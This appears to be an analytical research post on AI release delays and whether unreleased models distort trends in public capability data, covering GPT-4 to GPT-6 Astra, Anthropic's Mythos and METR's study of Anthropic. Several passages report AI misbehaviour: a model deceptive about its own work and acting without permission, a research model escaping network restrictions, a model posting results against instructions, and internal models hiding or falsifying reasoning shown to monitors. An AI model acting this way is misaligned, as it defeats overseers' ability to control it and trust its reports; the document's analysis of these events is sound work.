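It is hard to check whether the release delay has stayed constant, because companies announce when they release a model but seldom when they finished it. Analysts therefore measure the delay from whatever earlier date they can find. This may be the end of pretraining (the first phase of training), the end of the later training that makes the model useful and well behaved, or the day staff first used the model.

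### GPT-4 from three starting points

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. Buck and Anders use this seven-month figure. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives six months, counted from when the model became available inside OpenAI.

The date when all training ended is not public. OpenAI says it spent the six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. The mention of iteration suggests that the model was still changing, so the release delay in the strict sense could have been from a few days to about six months.

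METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months in those years. At that rate, a seven-month delay means the best internal model had twice the time horizon of the best public one, while with a one-month delay its horizon would have been only 10% longer.

Measuring delays from different starting points can also create a false trend. If an analyst measures GPT-4's delay from the end of pretraining and GPT-5's from the first outside tests, the delay falls from seven months to four weeks, but some of that drop comes from the change of starting point.

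### From o1 to GPT-5.5

Buck and Anders count ten months for o1, from November 2023, when an OpenAI project codenamed Q* already existed, to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. That is the age of the research that led to o1, and the model itself was probably younger.

The only evidence of the delay for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier, which means between January and April 2024. Anthropic released one version in June 2024 and a second in October, and Amodei didn't make clear which he meant. The delay was two to five months for the June version or six to nine for the October one. He seems more likely to have meant the June version, since the October one was an upgrade. If he meant only pretraining, the strict delay was shorter.

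For most models of 2025, the best available starting date for measuring the delay is the day outside testers first got access. The blogger miclchen collected these dates from public documents in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release. The UK's AI Security Institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November, 11 days before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

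The date testers got access to a model proves only that a testable version existed by then. The company may have had that version for months, or may still have been training the model. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's testers snapshots from different stages of training, starting about ten weeks before the release in May 2024. Testers worked on o3 for two to three weeks, but OpenAI had presented a version of the model 117 days before releasing it.

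The access dates still allow a rough comparison over time. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release. The lead time fell to ten weeks for GPT-4o, and from September 2024 it varied between about one and four weeks, with no clear trend. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days, compared with six months for GPT-4. Shorter testing is consistent with a shorter release delay, but a company can also shorten testing by starting it later.

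The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If companies followed it and tested only finished models, every release delay would be at least about four weeks.

GPT-5.5 may be the only OpenAI model since GPT-4 whose release delay can be measured from the end of pretraining. According to the newsletter natural20, OpenAI finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud in late March 2026, on the day the Claude Mythos leak became public, and Sam Altman told staff to expect it in a few weeks. SmarterX also reports that pretraining had ended, and Fortune (2026) described Spud as still in preparation on 10 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If GPT-5.5 is Spud, the delay fell from seven months for GPT-4 to about one month.

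The identification of Spud as GPT-5.5 depends on the timing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, began testing a version of GPT-5.5 on 2 April, about a week after the reported end of Spud's pretraining. OpenAI would have had to do much of the later training within that week, so the reports may have been late, or Spud may have been a different model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

The delay for Claude Mythos Preview depends on what counts as a public release. Anthropic first deployed the model internally on 24 February 2026. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave more than 40 organisations access, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reports that these organisations were to test it before Anthropic released similar models to the public. Claude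 Fable 5 followed on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview.

Treating Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos Preview is an inference. Anthropic may have finished Fable 5 much later, which would make Fable 5's own delay shorter than 105 days. Mythos Preview itself was still unreleased in late June.

A chart of the public frontier depends on when the public first got any model as good as Mythos Preview. If Fable 5 matched Mythos Preview, that date was probably 23 April, with the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. The public frontier would then have trailed Mythos Preview by 58 days. Anthropic's Logan Graham had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release models with similar powers, but he was talking about hacking, and models with similar scores on a general index can differ greatly in one skill.

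GPT-6 Astra had a known release delay of at least 27 days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September.

The following table lists the cases. "Minimum" means that a version of the model existed at least that long before release, even if OpenAI or Anthropic was still training it.

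| Model | Release | Counted from | Delay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | End of pretraining | About 7 months | Reported | Buck and Anders |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | First internal availability | 6 months | Reported | *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Training in early 2024 | 2–5 months (6–9 for the October version) | Inferred | Amodei's remark |
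| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Existence of Q* | 10 months | Inferred, age of the research | Buck and Anders |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Public presentation | 117 days | Minimum | Epoch AI's dates |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | First outside access | 28 days | Minimum | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | First outside tests | 11 days | Minimum | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | First outside access | 12 days | Minimum | miclchen |
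| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | End of Spud's pretraining | About 1 month | Inferred | natural20 |
| Mythos Preview, as Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | First internal use | 105 days | Inferred | AI Futures notes blog, Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's finding on cyber risk | 27 days | Minimum | Help Net Security |

### Paused training and withheld releases

In late September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

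OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions, so the base model's release delay kept growing when counted from the end of pretraining. GPT-6.1 Astra has no release delay when counted from the end of all training, because it never came out, and the count starts again from zero for any later version.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation delayed its next flagship by two months at most. At 15 points a year, that delay amounts to at most 2.5 points. Rivals could also have filled the gap with their own releases. Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic clearly ahead, and he suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until somebody caught up. If both companies waited for others to catch up, caution at one would lengthen the delay at the other.

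OpenAI also paused training twice, and a training pause affects the curves differently from a release delay. Suppose a laboratory improves by 15 points a year and releases every model after two months, so that its internal lead is 2.5 points. If it stops training for a month, its internal frontier stays flat while the public frontier keeps rising as the laboratory releases models it has already finished. The lead shrinks to 1.25 points, then returns to 2.5 points when the public frontier goes through the same flat month two months later. If the laboratory instead keeps training but holds back all releases for a month, the public frontier stops at once, the release delay grows to three months and the lead grows to 3.75 points. The public chart has the same flat month either way, although the internal frontier slowed only in the first case.

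OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and affected reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error phase after pretraining, for models meant for release. OpenAI explained the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Help Net Security reports that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

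The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model escaped its network restrictions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). It did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. Eleven days without progress would set OpenAI's internal frontier back about 0.45 points, and two weeks about 0.6. The pause covered evaluation as well as training, so it also lengthened the delay for any finished model that was waiting for its tests.

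On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new requirements for containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Containment mainly slows the internal frontier. Safeguards against misuse by customers can lengthen the release delay without slowing research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

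A company can also withdraw a model from its own staff. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an OpenAI model that made headlines for its mathematics in May 2026 and was still unreleased in late July. OpenAI took it offline after it had, among other things, posted benchmark results online against instructions, and later redeployed it internally with better safeguards. The withdrawal didn't change what the public could use, but an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon acknowledged that it had slowed research inside the company.

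### Models that may stay internal

Some unreleased models were never candidates for release. Anthropic's Model 2, which finished training in July, was heavily used inside the company for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Counting such a model's age as a release delay would be misleading, but the public frontier still lags behind the model until a released one is equally good.

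Mills (2026) makes the broadest claim about withheld models in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen people with knowledge of the internal debates told her that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. The article also reports that the best internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

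Mills describes two proposals the companies are discussing. One is to keep future frontier models internal, so the public frontier would stop advancing while the internal one continued to rise. The other is to stop training new models, which would halt the internal frontier and let the public one catch up if the companies released the models they already had. Someone with only public data could at first mistake one policy for the other.

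Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had formally decided to stop releases, according to unwire.hk. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Such a delay slows the internal frontier.

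Mills's sources are numerous but anonymous, and many are worried about the models, so they may be more alarmed than their colleagues. The phrase "far more powerful" also comes without a score or a completion date, and faster progress can widen the gap between internal and released models even if the delay is unchanged. The difficulty of making the models safe is better evidence that delays are growing, because it gives the companies a reason to wait despite competition.

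Some of Mills's sources favour a compromise in which the companies would offer their best models only through products for fields such as science or business. This would make the public frontier harder to define, because METR and Epoch AI need to run a model on their own tasks and couldn't do so if it were available only inside a chemistry product, for example.

### What the delays imply for the slope

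If the release delay grows by D′ months each month, the public slope is (1 − D′) times the internal slope. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were released 29 months apart, and the delay may have shrunk from seven months to one in that time. D′ would then be −6/29, or about −0.21, and the public slope would be about 21% steeper than the internal one. This assumes that GPT-5 was only four weeks old at release. If it was four months old, which is close to o3's minimum age at release, the public slope would be about 10% steeper.

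Even 10% may be too much, because the seven months for GPT-4 include all the training after pretraining. If OpenAI finished that training a month before release, and later models came out four months after their training ended, the delay grew and the public slope was too flat.

The evidence for 2026, by contrast, suggests that delays grew. According to Rodriguez, three internal Anthropic models beat every public model in METR's data, and The Indian Express reports that the oldest was completed in July. The public frontier was therefore at least three to four months behind in early November. If the delay was about one month in January, it grew by two to three months over those ten months. But almost the only evidence for the January figure is that Claude Opus 4.6 was delayed by at least 12 days. If the delay was already three months in January, it may not have grown at all.

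The last column of the next table gives the internal pace if the public chart rises by 14 points a year.

| Period | Assumed delay | D′ | Error in public slope | Internal pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to August 2025 | Falls from 7 months to 1 | −0.21 | 21% too steep | 11.6 points a year |
| | Falls from 7 months to 4 | −0.10 | 10% too steep | 12.7 |
| | Constant | 0 | None | 14 |
| | Grows from 1 month to 4 | 0.10 | 10% too flat | 15.6 |
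| January to early November 2026 | Constant | 0 | None | 14 |
| | Grows from 1 month to 3 | 0.20 | 20% too flat | 17.5 |
| | Grows from 1 month to 4 | 0.30 | 30% too flat | 20 |

A shrinking delay followed by a growing one could hide a large acceleration in internal progress. If the public frontier had risen by 14 points a year in both periods, the internal pace could have increased by 72%, from 11.6 to 20 points a year. The internal pace could also have stayed the same or fallen slightly.

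The shrinking delay is a poor explanation for the faster public trend that Epoch AI finds from April 2024 onward. By May 2024, the lead time for outside testers of OpenAI's models had already dropped to about two and a half months. It fell by less than two more months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, which came out 23 months later, and a drop of that size would make the public slope only 8% too steep. If anything, the larger drop before GPT-4o exaggerated the earlier pace and made the 2024 acceleration look smaller than it was.

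Estimates of the distortion vary widely depending on which two models are compared. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.5, both counted from the end of pretraining, implies that the delay fell by six months over 37 months, which makes the public slope 16% too steep. The delays for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were released less than three months apart, can't be meaningfully compared because one is counted from first internal use and the other is a minimum. Taken at face value, the figures of 105 and 27 days would make the public slope almost twice as steep as the internal one.

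Better dates would help only if they covered more releases. Suppose five models came out at three-month intervals, and their delays were known exactly and varied around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. The standard error of D′ would be 0.16, so even a measured D′ of 0.3 would be less than two standard errors from zero. The table of cases has only four releases for 2026, and none has a published date for the end of all training.

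The cases are also a biased selection. Buck and Anders chose GPT-4 and o1 because they were big examples of early inside knowledge, and Mythos became famous because Anthropic held it back. Ordinary releases attract less attention, so a list of well-known delays contains too many long ones. Delays measured from the start of outside testing are biased the other way, because they leave out any time before testers got access. The list includes no Google models, although Gemini 3 Pro set a record on Epoch's index. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, miclchen found only that testers had access for "a number of weeks".

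Recent delays will also be underestimated if an analyst leaves out unreleased models, since the models with the longest waits haven't come out yet. Including them requires equally good information about earlier years, and hardly any exists. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's unreleased model from 2022 only in November 2026, when METR published its findings. Companies disclosed much more about their internal models in 2026 than before, which would make withholding seem to have become more common even if it hadn't.

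Release delays therefore probably shortened modestly from 2023 to 2025, mostly at OpenAI and mostly before mid-2024. They probably lengthened somewhat in 2026, but the evidence can't establish how quickly.

### What researchers expected

Before the events of 2026, many researchers expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. According to the abstract, 17 of all 25 held the looser expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding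 or research skills for internal use.

The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take rapid AI progress seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and most declined or didn't reply. Seven of the 25 participants came from a literature search for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts.

The most common reason for expecting internal use, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power, which a company can use to serve customers or do its own research. One of them suggested $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company short of chips would have a strong reason to keep the model for itself. But ten participants pointed to the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release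 models, and a startup founder thought people overestimate secrecy because holding back a model is expensive.

The third most common reason for keeping a model internal, given in six interviews, was security, including the fear that others would misuse or copy the model. A company's inability to control its own model was not among the three most common reasons, although it was the main concern in the OpenAI cancellation and in Mills's interviews a year later.

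The forecasts also depend on what counts as a model capable of AI research. Field and colleagues told participants that it meant a model that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, while Anthropic was selling Claude models to the public. By that definition, the four participants who expected public release have been right so far. The ten who expected secrecy may still be right about models that can do research largely on their own.

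## What data from inside Anthropic and OpenAI show about the slope

The most direct way to test whether unreleased models distort the slope is to fit a trend to a laboratory's released models, fit it again with the unreleased ones added, and compare the slopes. Outsiders had almost no data for this test before November 2026, when METR published an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress that includes unreleased models, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models since 2022 predict code.

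### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck might soon stop it. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic let it see, which included benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training, and records of which employees had contributed which advances. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic considered the information too sensitive to share.

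In exchange, Anthropic could delete any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it deleted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on deleted material, which they do. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, defended the deletions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check.

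Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on a chart of AECI scores. The chart includes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively.

### Growth since October 2025

METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the deleted evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

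The confidence interval reflects scatter in the scores but not uncertainty about the method of analysis. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across analysis choices. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

The 1.4 figure is arguably more relevant to the frontier of the whole industry. OpenAI's models led Epoch AI's index from December 2025 into the spring, so some of Anthropic's faster progress may have been catching up. But METR's investigation covered unreleased models only at Anthropic. If rivals' internal models were improving as quickly as Anthropic's, leaving them out would make 1.4 too low.

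The result also depends on the earlier pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 AECI points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15. The line that Anthropic fitted in the spring had a slope of 13.6, which would make the recent pace 2.1 times as fast. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration would be a return to a more normal pace.

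METR also warns that AECI may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to benchmarks in general on the same grounds. His comparison uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His criticism is a reason to doubt what the AECI slope means for research, but he doesn't offer an alternative estimate of Anthropic's progress.

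METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI contributed 72 percentage points of the 90% increase in pace, and other causes alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks those other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The researchers interviewed gave different explanations for the acceleration. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another favoured a different explanation, which Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it had nothing to do with AI. The measured acceleration is the same whatever caused it, but a forecast depends on the cause, since hiring and research feedback may not continue at the same rate.

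METR's result is less likely to reflect confirmation bias if its team expected something different. Mowshowitz writes that the team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The estimate with and without unreleased models

Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR said its figure of 1.9 was higher because it included data from new, unreleased models. Given an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, the new pace would be about 26 points a year at 1.7 and about 29 at 1.9. After a year, a forecast using the lower rate would be about 3 points too low, equal to five to six weeks of progress at the higher rate.

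This is the closest available comparison of the two slopes, but it is sound only if the 1.7 was calculated from public models alone, and METR's explanation doesn't establish that. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a fit that includes it already contains a withheld model, even if it leaves out Models 2, 3 and 4. A sound comparison also requires the system card and METR to use the same starting date for the acceleration and the same fitting method.

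Even in a clean comparison, the difference of about a tenth between 1.7 and 1.9 could easily be chance. It lies well inside METR's interval, but the two estimates share most of their data, so their errors partly cancel and the interval's width isn't quite the right measure of how far apart chance could put them. METR's interval implies a standard error of roughly 0.33. If the fit covered twelve models finished a month apart, with the last three unreleased, adding or removing those three would typically change the estimate by up to about 0.4 through chance alone, twice the 0.2 difference between the two estimates.

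A constant release delay could also produce the difference. Suppose progress inside Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast in October 2025 and stayed at that rate. If every model is released three months after completion, public models continue to improve at the old pace until January 2026. A least-squares line through public releases from the 12 months starting that October would have a slope about 1.76 times the old one. With a four-month delay, it would be 1.67 times the old one. Outsiders would measure the full 1.9-fold increase once their data started after public progress had sped up.

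The slope depends just as much on how the models are dated. METR must have placed Models 2, 3 and 4 by some internal date, presumably the end of training. If it placed released models by their release dates, the line would be too steep. In the example with twelve models, a one-month release delay for the first nine would raise the slope by about 10%, from a true 1.7 to 1.87, and a two-month delay would raise it by 18%.

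The chart suggests that METR did not use completion dates for one group of models and release dates for the other. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models, which would be a strange coincidence if METR had mixed the two kinds of date. dprkay thinks each pair consists of two versions of the same pretrained model. METR may then have dated both versions by a common internal event, or given the internal version the date of its public counterpart. Either method would treat the two versions alike, but only the first would date all the models on the same basis, because Model 4 has no public counterpart among the pairs dprkay lists.

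The pairs also give a small but direct measurement of the hidden lead. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. If dprkay is right about their common origin, this is the difference between versions of the same model. A constant difference would not change the slope, but two pairs a few months apart are only weak evidence that the difference is constant. Model 4 has a larger lead and no public counterpart yet.

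The internal data changed METR's view of Anthropic's public statements more clearly than it changed the fitted slope. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed a risk report Anthropic published in August, a private version of it, and other internal data. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone who relied on Anthropic's public account in August would therefore have underestimated the acceleration, whether or not the scores of released models gave the right slope.

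### A jump at Mythos or a lasting change of pace

Peter Wildeford and Mowshowitz think only the internal models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos, because capability keeps rising too steeply across Models 2, 3 and 4 for the old pace to have resumed.

A single jump could account for much of the measured acceleration. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend. If every later model had beaten that trend, which rose 15 points a year, by the same amount, a straight line fitted to the year from October 2025 would rise about 24 points a year. That is 1.6 times the old pace and within METR's interval. The real effect would be smaller, because Claude Opus 4.7, which came after Mythos Preview, scored only about a point above the old trend.

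The progress after the jump distinguishes the two accounts. Model 4 finished training seven or eight months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally. At the old pace, it would score about 10 points higher than Mythos Preview. At the 27 to 29 points a year that dprkay finds for the Mythos line, it would score about 17 or 18 points higher. An error of a few points in either model's score wouldn't account for the difference between these two predictions, but the error bars on the chart are large, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise.

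dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways. Three of the versions come without a stated slope: public models only, Opus models only, and the largest model family at each date (first Opus, then Mythos). The rest of the findings are as follows.

| Version of the chart | What dprkay finds |
|---|---|
| All models, trend lines removed | Model 2 and the early Model 3 are 1.6–1.7 points from public models with the same dates |
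| No Sonnet models, with a jump at Mythos | The slope after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier one |
| The same, with the slope changing ten weeks after the early Mythos Preview | 1.69 times |
| No Sonnet or Mythos models | The recent slope is 34.8 points a year |

Leaving out Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model family, avoids comparing a smaller model with a larger one. The resulting fit has both a jump and a change of slope, and it matches the data quite well. dprkay agrees that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone. The jump accounts for some of the increase that METR's fit attributes to the slope, so the multiple falls from 1.9 to between 1.6 and 1.7.

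The ten-week wait accounts for the time researchers need to learn to use a better model and to train the next one with its help. If internal use of Mythos caused the faster pace, the slope shouldn't change on the day Mythos appears. An immediate bend makes more sense if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Moving the bend raises the later slope only from 1.63 to 1.69, so the data can hardly distinguish the two dates.

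The acceleration remains even without the Mythos models. The Opus models gain 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models, and dprkay suspects that Opus was catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. In the spring, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were 4.8 points apart relative to the old trend. At those rates, the gap would close in roughly seven to ten months. The catch-up would then end, and either Opus would slow down or the Mythos line would steepen.

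Opus 5.5, which is publicly available, is already close to the Mythos trend line, as dprkay notes. Anthropic released it on 22 September, seven months after Mythos Preview's first internal use. If capability had jumped once at Mythos and then kept rising at 15 points a year, the trend would by then have been about 7 points below the steeper Mythos line. Opus 5.5's position near that line is therefore evidence against a single jump. Wildeford overstates the case when he says that the acceleration is visible only in internal models, although they do add later data points that make it easier to see.

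If training compute grew steadily, it is still puzzling that Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. One explanation dprkay considers is that Mythos Preview received as much compute as the long-run trend predicts, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 received much less. The public frontier would then have fallen increasingly behind because Anthropic sold smaller models, making the public slope shallower than the internal one.

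dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic's pace is now about twice the old one but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. The slope would still be rising, and the newest unreleased models would matter more than their small effect on the year's average implies. A fit with one bend can't test this, because it assigns a single slope to everything after October 2025.

### OpenAI's measure of pretraining

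OpenAI's data concern only pretraining, which produces a base model that predicts text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published how well its base models predict a held-out dataset, material kept out of their training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the dataset and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0.

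GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these scores use natural logarithms, the models gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37% and 40% respectively. OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8, which corresponds to a probability above 45%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics after an upgrade to a model scoring about 0.76. Pachocki expects more unforeseen abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

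In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR. It covers 13 models, and the dataset comes from OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Their chart places models by release date and includes one internal model, which they left out of the fit.

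The sevenfold figure is so high partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so most of the early fall must have come between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The total early fall of 0.08, spread over the roughly three years to GPT-5.2, is 0.027 a year, close to METR's figure for the whole early period. A fit that began with GPT-4 would have a much flatter early line, which could push the ratio far above seven. The absolute change of about 0.13 a year is therefore a more stable measure of the bend than the ratio.

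GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, has a log-perplexity similar to that of GPT-5.5, from April 2026. METR and Epoch AI fit their capability trends to record-setting models. On a chart of only those models, log-perplexity would drop to this level in early 2025, stay there for about 14 months, and then fall again in what would look like a second large step. METR's two-line fit treats GPT-4.5 as one point among the others, so the timing and sharpness of the break depend on including weaker base models released after GPT-4.5.

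### Whether a changing delay could produce the bend

If the time from the end of pretraining to release shrank in 2026, the fall after February is too steep. The next table applies the formula for a changing delay to the nine months from February to November and leaves the earlier rate at 0.022.

| Change in the time from pretraining to release | Underlying fall per year | Compared with the earlier rate |
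|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 6 months | 0.094 | 4.3 times |
| Shrinks by 3 months | 0.117 | 5.3 times |
| None | 0.156 | 7.1 times |
| Grows by 3 months | 0.234 | 10.6 times |

Even an extreme change in the release delay would leave progress several times as fast as before the bend. The public score, on which lower is better, barely improved before the bend, so at that rate releasing a base model six months sooner lowers it by only 0.011, less than a tenth of its fall since February. To create the whole bend, the delay would have had to shrink by 55 months within nine months, which is impossible.

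A delay that grew before February 2026 and shrank afterwards would need less extreme changes. If base models had improved at a constant rate, matching both of METR's slopes would require that rate to be about 0.047 a year. The delay would also have to grow by 21 months up to February, then return to its original length by November. OpenAI would have had to release products for years while holding back much better base models. GPT-4.5 is evidence against this, because OpenAI sold it in early 2025 even though it scored well above products released around the same time.

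Repeated use of one old base model could produce a similar pattern in the dates. If a company builds several products on the same base, the time from pretraining to release grows with each product. But the public and internal curves would both be flat because the company had no better base model. A bend caused by better base models replacing the old one would be a real change inside the laboratory, and release dates would distort only the apparent timing of that change.

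The known dates also make it unlikely that a shrinking delay explains the bend. The best estimate of the delay between the end of pretraining and release is seven months for GPT-4 and about one month for GPT-5.5, if that model is the one codenamed Spud. Most of the time between the two models came before METR's break. If the delay shrank gradually over those years, it would have made the early decline look slightly too fast, so the true bend would be sharper than the one on the chart.

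Dates are a greater problem for the unreleased model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) labels the points on OpenAI's chart by "release or evaluation date", but the internal model can have only an evaluation date. METR's later line falls by 0.013 a month. If the internal model would take two months to reach the public, its point is two months too far to the left compared with points plotted by release date, and a model exactly on the trend would appear 0.026 below the line.

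Mowshowitz sees a further gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model. That gap alone doesn't place the internal model below the line, since the line also predicts a lower score for any later model. The gap would suggest that hidden progress was faster still only if it exceeded 0.013 for each month between the two models, after allowing for the different kinds of date. METR left the internal model out, so the bend can't be an effect of mixing internal and public models.

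Outsiders could use the models but had missed the bend because they had no comparable log-perplexity scores for them. Once OpenAI published the scores, the public frontier alone was enough to show that pretraining had sped up.

### Stalled pretraining, tokenizers and what the score leaves out

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the bend. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming together at once. gw counts five to six months from Spud to GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large training run of three to four months. gw also suggests that OpenAI could quickly use computing power it had accumulated. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for omitting it.

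OpenAI gives a similar explanation. According to a footnote reported by The Free Press Journal, it attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. It adds that AI already had meaningful input into the design of its latest models. OpenAI knows its training history better than outsiders do, but its researchers could misjudge how much AI contributed to work they consider their own.

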